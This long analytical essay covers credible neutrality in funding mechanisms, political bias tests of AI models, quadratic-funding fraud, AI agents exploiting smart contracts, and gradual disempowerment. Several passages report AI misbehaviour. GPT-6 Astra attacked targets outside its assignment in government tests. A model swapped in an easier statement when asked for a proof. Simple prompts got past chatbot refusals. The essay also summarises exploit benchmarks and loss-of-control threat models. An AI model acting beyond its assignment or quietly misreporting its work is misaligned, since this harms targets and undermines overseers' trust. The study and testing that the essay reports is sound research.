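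The jurors were an unreliable standard. Allan Niemerg, in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, reports that they disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They also exaggerated the differences between projects. Their median answer was that one project was worth five times as much as the other, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a programming tool, and couldn't have foreseen that Solidity would end up with roughly 25% of all the funding once the organizers had reconciled that answer with the rest.

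David Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and a related market, lists further problems in his notes, also titled *Deep Funding*. The formula for combining the jurors' answers greatly affected who got paid, and in the pilot one project received 30%, which jurors did not find reasonable. He also objects that nobody has defined success. A contestant can win by predicting the jurors' answers, whether or not those answers are right. For example, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* includes duemelin's description of building an entry around the scoring formula instead of guessing what jurors were thinking.

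The next round had $350,000 to distribute among 98 projects and the code they depend on. Niemerg built an app for it that gave jurors AI-written summaries and a recommended answer. Jurors praised the summaries, but only about 20 people completed the whole process, and most of the data came from people the program's leader had contacted personally. Niemerg proposes paying a project only if someone associated with it serves as a juror. That would bring in people who know the software, but they would all have a financial interest in the result.

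Spot checks are useful only if the people doing them are independent of the models they check, and the recommended answers can subtly weaken that independence. Niemerg based the recommendations on weights that Gasquez had calculated, and told the AI to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. Suppose jurors would agree with the recommendations 60% of the time if left alone, but half of them accept whatever the app suggests. Agreement would rise to 80%, and any model that resembles the adviser would look more accurate than it is.

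The organizers also kept considerable power. Three people decide which jurors' answers count. The organizers added their own project to the list of recipients by hand, to help deep funding pay for itself. They disclosed this, and the amount may be small, but the addition breaks Buterin's rule against writing specific people into a mechanism.

Buterin has mixed views on deep funding. Coinlive reports that in 2026 he praised it for avoiding excessive equality between projects and for using AI in a way that respects human agency. However, he thought it still belonged to a "stable era" in which a community could agree on principles of justice and pay for them together.

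### Markets with AI traders

Buterin expects AI to revive prediction markets because it can work for less than $1 an hour. A $50 subsidy for one question would not interest a human expert, but a bot that could answer 100,000 such questions would be competing for $5 million.

Deep funding has begun to test this by replacing its contest with a market. Yeung and colleagues wanted to stop builders from entering many versions of one model. If nine builders enter one model each and a tenth enters eleven equally good ones, the tenth has a 55% chance of winning, up from 10% with a single entry. In a market, builders stake money on each prediction, so backing eleven conflicting answers is expensive. They can also choose to bet only on projects they know.

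Traders buy tokens that pay out according to the jurors' assessment. If a project's developers bid the token for their own originality up to $1 and the jurors later settle on 80%, the developers lose 20 cents per token to whoever bet against them. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities during trading so that traders focus on a project's value instead of the jurors' known preferences. But outsiders then cannot check whether the jury is balanced while trading is under way.

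In the late-2025 trial, traders and model builders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organizers supplied about $44,000 so that traders could always buy and sell, and got back about $38,000. The trial showed that builders would take part for a modest cost, but ten traders are too few to establish that the market improved on its starting prices.

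The $350,000 round had attracted only $1,500 in trades when its organizers posted their update. Its starting prices for the 98 projects came from the model that had won the trial. If trading stays that thin, the model's estimates will largely decide who gets paid, although the design was meant to make AI only a participant in that decision.

A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. Each percentage point is worth $3,500 in funding. Suppose a project's developers buy 100,000 tokens at an average of 3 cents just before the market closes, pushing the project's share from 2% to 4%. If the jurors assess the share at 2%, the developers lose $1,000 on the tokens but gain $7,000 in funding. Gasquez warns that such last-minute trades could be worthwhile. Yeung and colleagues would let jurors examine suspicious prices and override them, which would work as long as someone notices the manipulation.

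Buterin also proposes using AI to settle disputes about how a market should pay out. AIs would rule in the early rounds, and a side that disagreed could escalate by staking more money. Humans would decide only the few cases in which both sides had staked a lot. The AIs would lose money if their rulings were reversed, which would give them an incentive to predict what humans would decide. But someone with a $30 claim may not be able to risk $1,000 on an appeal, so for small claims the AI's ruling would often be final.

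### Predicting people and voting for them

Models can be quite good at predicting what a crowd will do. In 2025, contestants had 36 hours to forecast how $1.5 million in Gitcoin grants would be divided. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the best of 11 models had an error score of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guessing. The winning models relied partly on how much projects had raised in earlier rounds, so a model can score well by predicting popularity without being able to recognize merit.

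The retrospective proposes keeping such forecasts as a substitute in case fake accounts distort the real vote. This would discourage attacks, but it would also let organizers choose between two results. If the vote gives a friend's project $10,000 and the model gives it $40,000, the organizers could quadruple the grant without breaking a rule. The retrospective acknowledges this danger and has no solution yet. Setting a written condition for discarding the vote before the round begins would at least narrow the organizers' discretion. One commenter doubted that anyone wanted to pay for simulated rounds.

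An AI delegate would have to predict one person instead of a crowd. Niemerg tried something similar by having a model imitate the ten most active jurors, but he abandoned the approach. The imitations tended to pick whichever option came first and to answer "five times" regardless of the projects.

Small biases like these matter when many people use the same model. Suppose 10,000 members vote through AI delegates, and 4,900 of them favor option A while 5,100 favor B. If the delegates get 3% of votes wrong in both directions, the errors almost cancel and B still wins, by 5,094 to 4,906. If the delegates make 3% errors only for members who favor B, 153 votes move to A, which wins by 5,053 to 4,947. Each member would see only that their own delegate was slightly unreliable, even though the combined errors changed the result.

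Gitcoin has also used AI to evaluate projects. Its *GG23 — AI ImpactQF & Regen Coordination* describes a round that distributed $96,000 among 50 environmental and social projects, based on donations from 579 people and assessments by two AI models. Using two models reduces dependence on the quirks of either one. It protects less well against manipulated applications, because text that skews one model's assessment may also skew the other's.

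### Tests that would justify larger roles

The evidence so far supports using AI as a market participant where enough others trade against it, and as an adviser whose user can overrule it. The evidence is too weak to justify AI delegates that vote unsupervised on close questions. A lone AI judge might be acceptable for small disputes if the loser could cheaply get a human decision, but not for dividing a large budget.

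Deep funding's supporters could answer Gasquez by setting aside some jurors' answers and testing whether the market, the winning model or a simple average of the other jurors' answers predicts them best. If the average did as well as the others, the AI would add expense without improving accuracy. Supporters could also show the AI's recommendations to a random half of the jurors to measure how much the advice changes their answers.

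To test AI delegates, an organization could ask 1,000 members to vote on a ballot that their delegates had already completed, with the options in random order. Whether the mismatches leaned the same way would matter more than how many there were. To test AI judges, a foundation could offer a prize to anyone who got a worthless application approved, and give half the attackers a copy of the model. If the attackers without a copy succeeded nearly as often, hiding the model would sacrifice verifiability for very little protection.

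## Whether an AI system's values can be neutral

Even an AI judge that nobody can trick has to rank some applications above others, and its ranking reflects its values, meaning whatever it treats as better or worse. A model acquires these values in training. Developers first have it learn from huge amounts of text, then reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that fit written principles. By Buterin's four rules, such a model is a poor candidate for neutrality.

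### A trained model under the four rules

Developers write outcomes into a model when they choose its training texts, instruct its raters and draft its principles. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives examples of character traits the company has rewarded in Claude since early 2024. One is withholding its opinion on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and another is respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones. These choices are sensible, but Anthropic made them. Buterin wants most of the information in a mechanism's result to come from the participants, but when someone asks Claude a one-sentence question about abortion, its training determines most of the answer.

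Outsiders can check only part of this process. Anthropic publishes the system prompt, the instructions that Claude receives before each conversation on its website. But nobody outside the company can rerun the training to confirm that the published traits shaped the model or that no others did. Some instructions are also hidden. Researchers who sent questions to xAI's Grok in 2026 found that each request carried about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) that they could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.

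Even if the principles behind an AI system are simple, the model itself is complex. One trait Anthropic wants Claude to have is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anyone can understand that principle, but training turns it into tiny changes to a vast set of numbers. Buterin worried about mechanisms with fifty parameters. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, and nobody can read them to see whom the model favors.

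Models also change often. Anthropic says it regularly revises the traits and the system prompt. It tested Claude Opus 4.1 in November 2025, and seven months later journalists were testing Opus 4.8. Each revision gives the developer a chance to respond to whoever holds power. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality just as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had been reporting tests for political bias since February 2025, so the timing doesn't prove that it changed Claude to please the government, but outsiders cannot rule that out.

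### Refusing, balancing and answering

A model can decline to take sides and still have values that favor one side. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races in 2026. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to say. When Convovo used the developer interfaces and required a single name, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

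OpenAI objected that most people use the app, which doesn't recommend candidates. That is a fair point about the headline figures, but Parikh says simple prompts got past the apps' refusals. He also found that before answering, ChatGPT searched more for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. An app that never names a candidate can still influence voters by emphasizing some issues, such as healthcare, over others.

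The death penalty shows why every way of responding involves a value judgment. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty in a test by The Washington Post, although most Americans have supported it for decades. Arguing against it takes a side, but so would following majority opinion. The developer would also have to decide whose majority counts, since every country in the European Union has abolished the death penalty.

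A balanced answer about the death penalty depends on which views the AI system's developer considers reasonable. The developer has to decide whether to include the view that drug dealers should be executed, and how much space to give to wrongful convictions compared with the wishes of victims' families. Presenting both sides also treats the death penalty as an open question, which many Europeans would dispute.

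Even refusing to answer can involve a value judgment. A model that won't discuss the death penalty but readily condemns slavery treats one moral question as open and the other as settled. Most people would agree with that distinction, but their agreement doesn't make it neutral. Refusals can also be uneven. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involved different countries. One version of Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, and a larger version did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%.

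### Approximations of neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) conclude from such problems that developers can only approximate neutrality. They partly repeat the philosophers' arguments about baselines and inaction. They add that the political center is itself a position, and that a model's answers vary at random, so even a model that was neutral on average would give some biased answers. They draw on Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, although Raz rejected neutrality as a political ideal.

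Fisher and colleagues describe eight approximations of neutrality. Four apply to a single answer: the system can refuse, give a related fact instead, present all reasonable views, or label a biased answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat all users alike, mirror each user's own views, or come with a public account of its leanings. The last relies on a variety of models with different biases. They rate each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control, and none does well on all five.

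Treating all users alike comes closest to meeting all the criteria, failing only on users' control. It is also closest to what Buterin means by neutrality, because it forbids discrimination between people. A model passes if it tells a liberal and a conservative the same thing about where to register to vote or about the death penalty, even if it always opposes the death penalty.

The researchers also tested how four models behaved. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. They call the desired responses subjective, and the two categories can overlap, as when opponents of the death penalty appeal to the right to life. GPT-4o, which performed best, also classified the answers. Human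 checkers agreed with 75% of its labels, but they checked only 15 answers per set of questions.

### Tests of even-handedness

The companies' own tests are larger. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

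- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side only
- refusing without good reason

The older models' bias scores reached 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Angry liberal questions led to the most biased answers. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

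OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. This figure understates how common bias is among political responses, because few conversations concern politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

A month later, Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. A model lost points if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of a sample, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes disagreed with Claude by accepting a pair as even-handed when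 one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

The Washington Post used a different method in June 2026. Conservatives had accused chatbots of bias against them, while Democrats feared that AI could start tilting to the right (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Six models answered political questions in 30 words each, and a reporter noted whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table combines the left-only and right-only answers into one figure, using data from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

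| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | One-sided answers in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 73% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 83% (GPT-5.5) |

The models changed between the two tests, but the tests also measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still give only one side when the question doesn't ask for either. The Post's evidence is limited, since its percentages imply only about 30 questions. Its 30-word limit also left little room for balance, although Gemini still managed to give balanced answers.

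Whether Grok or Claude was more neutral depends on how neutrality is measured. All of Claude's one-sided answers leaned left, while 40% of Grok's answers leaned left and 33% leaned right. Grok was therefore more balanced across the whole test, but Claude presented both sides more than twice as often. On transgender rights, Grok took only the right-leaning position, which matches the public stance of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, which is plausible but not proven by a match on one topic.

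A single score can also depend on the wording of the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ran a standard political quiz on eight open-weight models in 300 configurations. Most leaned libertarian-left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results considerably. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with real votes in parliaments, which outsiders can check. The comparison can show which parties a model resembles, but not which party, if any, is neutral.

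### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government has tried to require neutrality in the language models it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, lets agencies buy only models that are truthful, admit uncertainty, and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

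*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, implements this mostly by requiring disclosure. Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, help for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding the model's weights. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. National security systems are exempt.

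Disclosure fits Buterin's second rule because it lets outsiders look for favoritism without first agreeing on what neutrality is. The order fits the first rule less well. Its only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it calls an existential threat to reliable AI. A government that wanted models to favor no ideology would be unlikely to single out its opponents' ideology. The budget office omitted the example when it restated the principle, but the order still contains it.

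The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, has since retreated further. Its new contract terms are dated 28 September 2026 and effective 19 October, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). They require "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers and drop the ban on partisan judgments, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, says in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that nobody knows what the phrase means. Without a definition, a vendor's safest course is to avoid whatever it guesses the current administration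 dislikes.

### Letting the public choose

If no set of values is neutral, developers could still choose values by a neutral procedure, such as a public vote. This is attractive because people who lose a fair vote often accept the result, but it has problems that economists have long known from studying elections.

Three equally large groups might vote on how a model should handle questions about the death penalty. The first prefers refusal, then a balanced answer, then a straight answer. The second prefers a balanced answer, then a straight answer, then refusal. The third prefers a straight answer, then refusal, then a balanced answer. By two groups to one, refusal beats a balanced answer, a balanced answer beats a straight answer, and a straight answer beats refusal. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore pick the winner. If the first vote is between refusal and a balanced answer,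 refusal wins but then loses to a straight answer. If the first vote is between a balanced answer and a straight answer, the balanced answer wins but then loses to refusal.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces a consistent order, it respects unanimous preferences, it compares any two options using only how voters rank those two, and it doesn't make one voter a dictator.

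The theorem rules out a perfect procedure, but some procedures are still fairer than others. In the example, drawing the first pair by lot would give each option a one in three chance, and nobody could rig the draw. But someone would still have to choose the list of options and decide whether to poll Americans, Europeans or everyone. Fisher and colleagues also warn of majority bias. A vote that gives every voter equal weight can still produce a model that treats a small religion's beliefs as errors.

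### Many models and free exit

Another response is to stop seeking neutral models and let people choose among models with different values, as readers choose among newspapers. Buterin similarly argues that, for mechanisms in general, making it easier to leave helps where people may lose their say in decisions.

Chatbots already offer some political variety. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, two of them openly political, and describes conservative newcomers as dividing the market. But a chatbot presented as conservative may still lean left. Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only the left-leaning side in half of its answers to the Post and only the right-leaning side in 3%. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from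 their outputs, and this could also explain Arya's answers.

Concentration weakens the argument further, because popular models have more influence. If users split evenly between the two models in Convovo's study and got answers like those in the study, about half of the recommendations would go to Democrats. If 80% used GPT-6.1 Sol, 79% would. People choose a model largely for how well it works, so the best one could spread its values to many users who don't share them. They can switch to another model, but someone whose employer or benefits office chose the model can't.

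Leaving also requires people to notice the bias and mind it. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would state a model's leanings and where they come from, but they cite evidence that biased models influence even people who know about the bias. In an experiment at the University of Washington, both Democrats and Republicans moved toward the political leaning of the biased version of ChatGPT they used.

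### An agent for each person

A third reply is to let each person's AI share that person's values, as a lawyer argues for a client. The developer then doesn't have to decide who is right about the death penalty. Anthropic already lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own perspectives, within Anthropic's usage policy.

Current models don't serve all views equally well. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, instructions to adopt an authoritarian-left outlook failed to move most models in the intended direction on social questions. Better training might fix this, but it would not settle what an agent may do to other people for its user. If a landlord asks his agent to write a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, an agent that serves only him will write it, and one that refuses is applying a value he didn't choose. The tenant's own agent can advise her,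 but it can't limit what his may do. Somebody has to set that limit for everyone, and it will reflect a view about how far landlords may go.

This reply still reduces the problem, because people need common rules for what agents do to others but not for what an agent tells its own user about God or taxes.

### A credibly neutral way of choosing

The common rules can't be neutral in content, but the process for choosing them can be more or less credibly neutral. At one extreme, a company's staff rewrite the principles whenever they like. At the other, a randomly drawn panel might vote on options that anyone can propose, taken in random order, and the company would publish the result and leave it unchanged for two years. The panel does better on all four of Buterin's rules, but only for the principles, because it can't make the training verifiable or the model simple.

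Supporters of such a process could test it for agenda control by running it twice, with separate panels and briefing materials written by rival teams. If the two panels adopted mostly the same principles, the organizers would have had little influence on the result. If they didn't, the organizers would have as much power as the person who sets the order of votes.

The process also has to seem fair to the people who lose. Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left slant in some popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced answers more of them trusted. Researchers could similarly measure trust in the process by asking people of every party whether they accept it, both before and after they learn the outcome. If acceptance fell sharply among the losers, that would mean they had never really found the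 process fair.

Finally, the model has to follow the principles. Independent testers could check this across hundreds of wordings and many languages, both in the consumer app and through the developers' interface. The strongest evidence would be a later model following a principle that the panel chose and the company disliked, such as answering questions about the death penalty directly.

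## Whether neutral rules hold against far more capable participants

Each member of a randomly drawn panel gets one vote, but some members can still be better at persuading the others. Credible neutrality has always allowed for such differences. Buterin wrote in 2020 that a neutral mechanism treats people fairly only as far as possible, given how much their abilities and needs differ. He also expected it to be hard to keep rules both open and resistant to attack.

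Three of his four rules help an attacker as well as the public. Open code gives the attacker a full specification, simple code takes less time to understand, and code that rarely changes can be studied for years. Anyone can also copy a blockchain and practice attacking its contracts in private. Simplicity also helps defenders, because it leaves fewer places for mistakes.

Some capable participants use the rules in ways nobody intended, as the thief who took about a third of The DAO's ether did. Better design can prevent this, but it is much harder to protect people from a participant who uses the rules as intended and still wins nearly everything.

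### Quadratic funding and false identities

Quadratic funding works well among honest donors and fails badly against one dishonest person. Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018 for things that many people use, such as open-source software. A sponsor adds a subsidy to the donations. If the donors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the subsidy is this total minus the donations themselves.

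The formula corrects for donors' usual tendency to ignore the benefit to everyone else. If S is the sum of the square roots, one more dollar from donor i raises the project's total by S/√cᵢ dollars. She therefore stops giving when an extra dollar of project funding is worth √cᵢ/S to her. These values add up to 1 across all donors, so the project's last dollar is worth one dollar to them as a group. Economists consider this level of funding efficient, leaving aside who pays for the subsidy.

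Multiplying out the square shows that the subsidy is the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over every pair of donors. A single donor who gives $100 forms no pairs and gets no subsidy. If she spreads the same $100 over 100 false identities, they form 4,950 pairs worth $2 each, and the subsidy is $9,900. If the project is her own, she also gets her $100 back.

Making false identities expensive doesn't solve the problem, because n identities that give $1 each attract n² − n dollars in subsidies. At $50 per identity, the fraud becomes profitable with the 52nd, and each additional identity increases the profit. Sponsors usually have a fixed budget and scale the subsidies down to fit, which limits how much the fraud can take but leaves less for honest projects. With a budget of $10,000, a project with 100 real one-dollar donors would have to split the money equally with an impostor using 100 false identities.

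Someone therefore has to verify that the donors are separate people. Checking government documents excludes people without papers and lets a state decide who counts. Iris scans make everyone depend on the maker of the scanner. Asking members to vouch for newcomers favors the well connected. Buterin accepted centralized identity checks in 2020 as a stopgap until decentralized ones were available.

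Even a perfect identity check would not stop collusion. A project could pay 100 real people $5 each to donate $1 of the project's own money, spending $500 on bribes to collect a $9,900 subsidy. A system called MACI counters this by encrypting people's choices so that they cannot prove to a briber what they did. An operator decrypts and counts the choices. Zero-knowledge proofs keep the operator from miscounting, but users still have to trust the operator not to tell the briber who did as they were paid to do. Another defense reduces the subsidy for pairs of donors who often support the same projects. It needs no such operator, but it penalizes real communities, such as villagers who all give to the same school and the same well.

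### Trading bots and a borrowed majority

Ethereum's traders are already very unequal. Anyone may run a trading bot, but few people can write one that beats the others. A bot that sees a large pending purchase can buy first and sell to the customer at a higher price. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, described bots competing for such opportunities. Flashbots counted at least $675 million in profits from ordering transactions between January 2020 and September 2022. Some of this trading is useful because it brings prices on different exchanges into line.

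Small differences in ability matter a great deal when the fastest participant takes the whole prize. A bot that is always a millisecond ahead wins every race. Exchanges can reduce this advantage by settling a batch of trades at one price, and traders can encrypt their orders until the sequence is fixed. But someone has to calculate the common price or hold the decryption keys, so these remedies can bring back a party whom traders must trust.

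Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, weighted votes by deposited tokens and let a two-thirds majority carry out an urgent proposal after one day. In April 2022, someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for the length of a single transaction and used it to pass a proposal that sent them the project's funds. The project lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

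The contract counted every token equally, as its designers intended, but they had assumed that voters would have a lasting interest in the project. Counting only tokens held before the proposal would have prevented this attack. When Beanstalk reopened, it had several key holders carry out its votes, which made it safer but less trust-minimized.

### What AI agents can do to contracts

In December 2025, Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues published a study with Anthropic on AI attackers, *Smart Contracts*, which shares its title with Szabo's essay. They gave ten AI models copies of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models had up to eight attempts of an hour each to take the money in a simulated blockchain. Together, they succeeded on 207 contracts.

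Some of those thefts happened before the models' training data ended, so the models might have read about them. Among 34 later thefts, three models reproduced 19, worth up to $4.6 million. The success rate on these later thefts rose from 2% to 56% in a year. Xiao and colleagues also report that the value of the simulated thefts doubled every 1.3 months. But two contracts accounted for 92% of that value, so the success rate is the better measure of skill.

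All these contracts were known to be vulnerable. In a more realistic test, two models searched 2,849 recent contracts that had no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One model's search cost $3,476, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw. That profit is small, but it would grow if models got cheaper or better. In one case the researchers could not find the developer to warn, and an attacker used the flaw four days after the agents had discovered it.

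Tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In February, OpenAI and two crypto firms released EVMbench, on which the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, then tried five agents on each of 22 thefts that took place after the release of every model in the study. None of the agents completed a theft, although the best detector recognized 65% of the flaws.

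Two months later, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model reproduced each of the 12 thefts in the test, all reported after 1 January 2026, and took $35 million in simulated money. Mythos Preview was stronger, but its test was probably also easier. It had eight attempts at each contract, and the original version of Anthropic's test supplied the source code and a large starting balance. The agents in the study by Peng and colleagues had to collect the data and prepare the tokens themselves. Twelve cases is also a very small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own model, though it has published the test so others can repeat it.

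*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 historical thefts to test how well AI agents exploit and patch flaws in smart contracts. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% at exploiting flaws and 23.4% at patching them. A patch counted as successful only if the contract blocked the attack and still accepted earlier legitimate transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks it was given but kept the contract usable in only 1.1% of cases. The scores don't prove that attack is easier, because the two tasks used different cases and gave the agents different information. A bigger problem for defenders is that only 153 of the 541 cases involved a contract designed to be replaceable, and for most of the others even a perfect patch would have come too late.

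The most capable models have since moved beyond these tests. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026, as a precaution. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level in its framework, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was rating its own model, and the rating advertises the model's power as well as limiting who may use it. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Such an attack doesn't require a malicious owner, so penalties aimed at dishonest people may not prevent it.

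It is less clear how much AI has been used in real thefts. Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, writes that AI-assisted attacks stopped being experimental toward the end of 2025 and that exploits have increased since. He writes for a security firm, and an increase could have other causes, but his account is consistent with the test results.

### Losing control without a broken rule

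*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it. Governments have served citizens partly because they needed taxes and soldiers, and companies have served people because they needed workers and customers. If AI systems take over that work, both depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Each step can be legal and voluntary, since a firm that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that replaces them with AI.

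Property rules offer little protection because they set no limit on what a successful participant may accumulate. If AI-run businesses held 1% of all wealth and grew by 20% a year while everything else grew by 3%, they would hold half of it after about thirty years without stealing anything. Where votes are weighted by tokens or stake, voting power would shift to them too, and Ethereum's rules don't require validators to be people.

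If people own the AI systems, humanity as a whole keeps its wealth, although most individuals could still lose their influence to a small group of owners. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control but don't establish how likely that is. Voters may also act in time, since each person has one vote whether or not they are economically useful. But the change would be gradual, and the people profiting from each step would oppose reversing it.

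One response is to reserve votes or certain property for humans. This would fit Buterin's rule against naming specific people, because humanity is a very broad group. But it would require the same identity checks as quadratic funding, and a person could still vote or own property on an AI system's behalf.

In *d/acc*, Buterin concedes that spreading AI widely without attention to defense does not adequately address the danger that people as a whole lose power to AI systems. He would begin with AI as a tool rather than an independent agent. People would then work more and more closely with it, through technologies such as brain-computer interfaces, until superintelligence combined humans and machines. This would close the gap in ability instead of changing the rules. However, the technology people need to keep up may arrive later than the AI itself, and those who couldn't afford it or didn't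 want it would still fall behind.

### Proving that a program is secure

Buterin is more optimistic about code, because a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. It takes some work to find the two primes whose product is 3,599, but anyone can multiply 59 by 61 to confirm the answer. Formal verification applies the same principle to software. A developer states precisely what a program must do, somebody writes a mathematical proof that it does, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. Developers can therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

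Few developers used to write proofs about their code because it took so much work. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, argues that AI removes much of that work. A user would have to read only the proved statement, not the whole program. For example, one project is writing the part of Ethereum's software that runs smart contracts in fast low-level code. It aims to prove that this version always gives the same results as a slower one that people can read.

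In September 2026 Buterin rejected the idea that AI hacking dooms cybersecurity. He reasoned that an AI able to prove famous mathematical theorems could also prove that a complicated program is secure, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. Developers used to verify only the parts they considered critical, but he now thinks they can and must verify entire programs. Almost 90% of his wealth is in crypto, so he stands to lose money if he is wrong, but he also has a motive to hold this view.

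The difficulty is defining "secure". Buterin accepts that a definition can be more than a thousand lines long and still omit something important. For user interfaces, the definition can be as long as the code itself, according to *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, a Turkish report on his September remarks. He expects clearer benefits for messaging protocols, cryptography, and sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer.

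Buterin also lists failures in formally verified software. In 2025, a cryptography library turned out to produce different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines, because its developers had not finished verifying one part. He adds that ten versions of Ethereum's software could be provably equivalent and still share one fatal flaw. He once asked an AI model to prove a statement, and it substituted an easier one, so someone still has to check what the proof establishes.

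The thefts from bridges show that a proof's usefulness depends on what it proves. A proof that nobody could create tokens without bitcoin behind them might have protected Liquid's users, but no proof about KelpDAO's contracts would have helped, because the false information came from outside those contracts.

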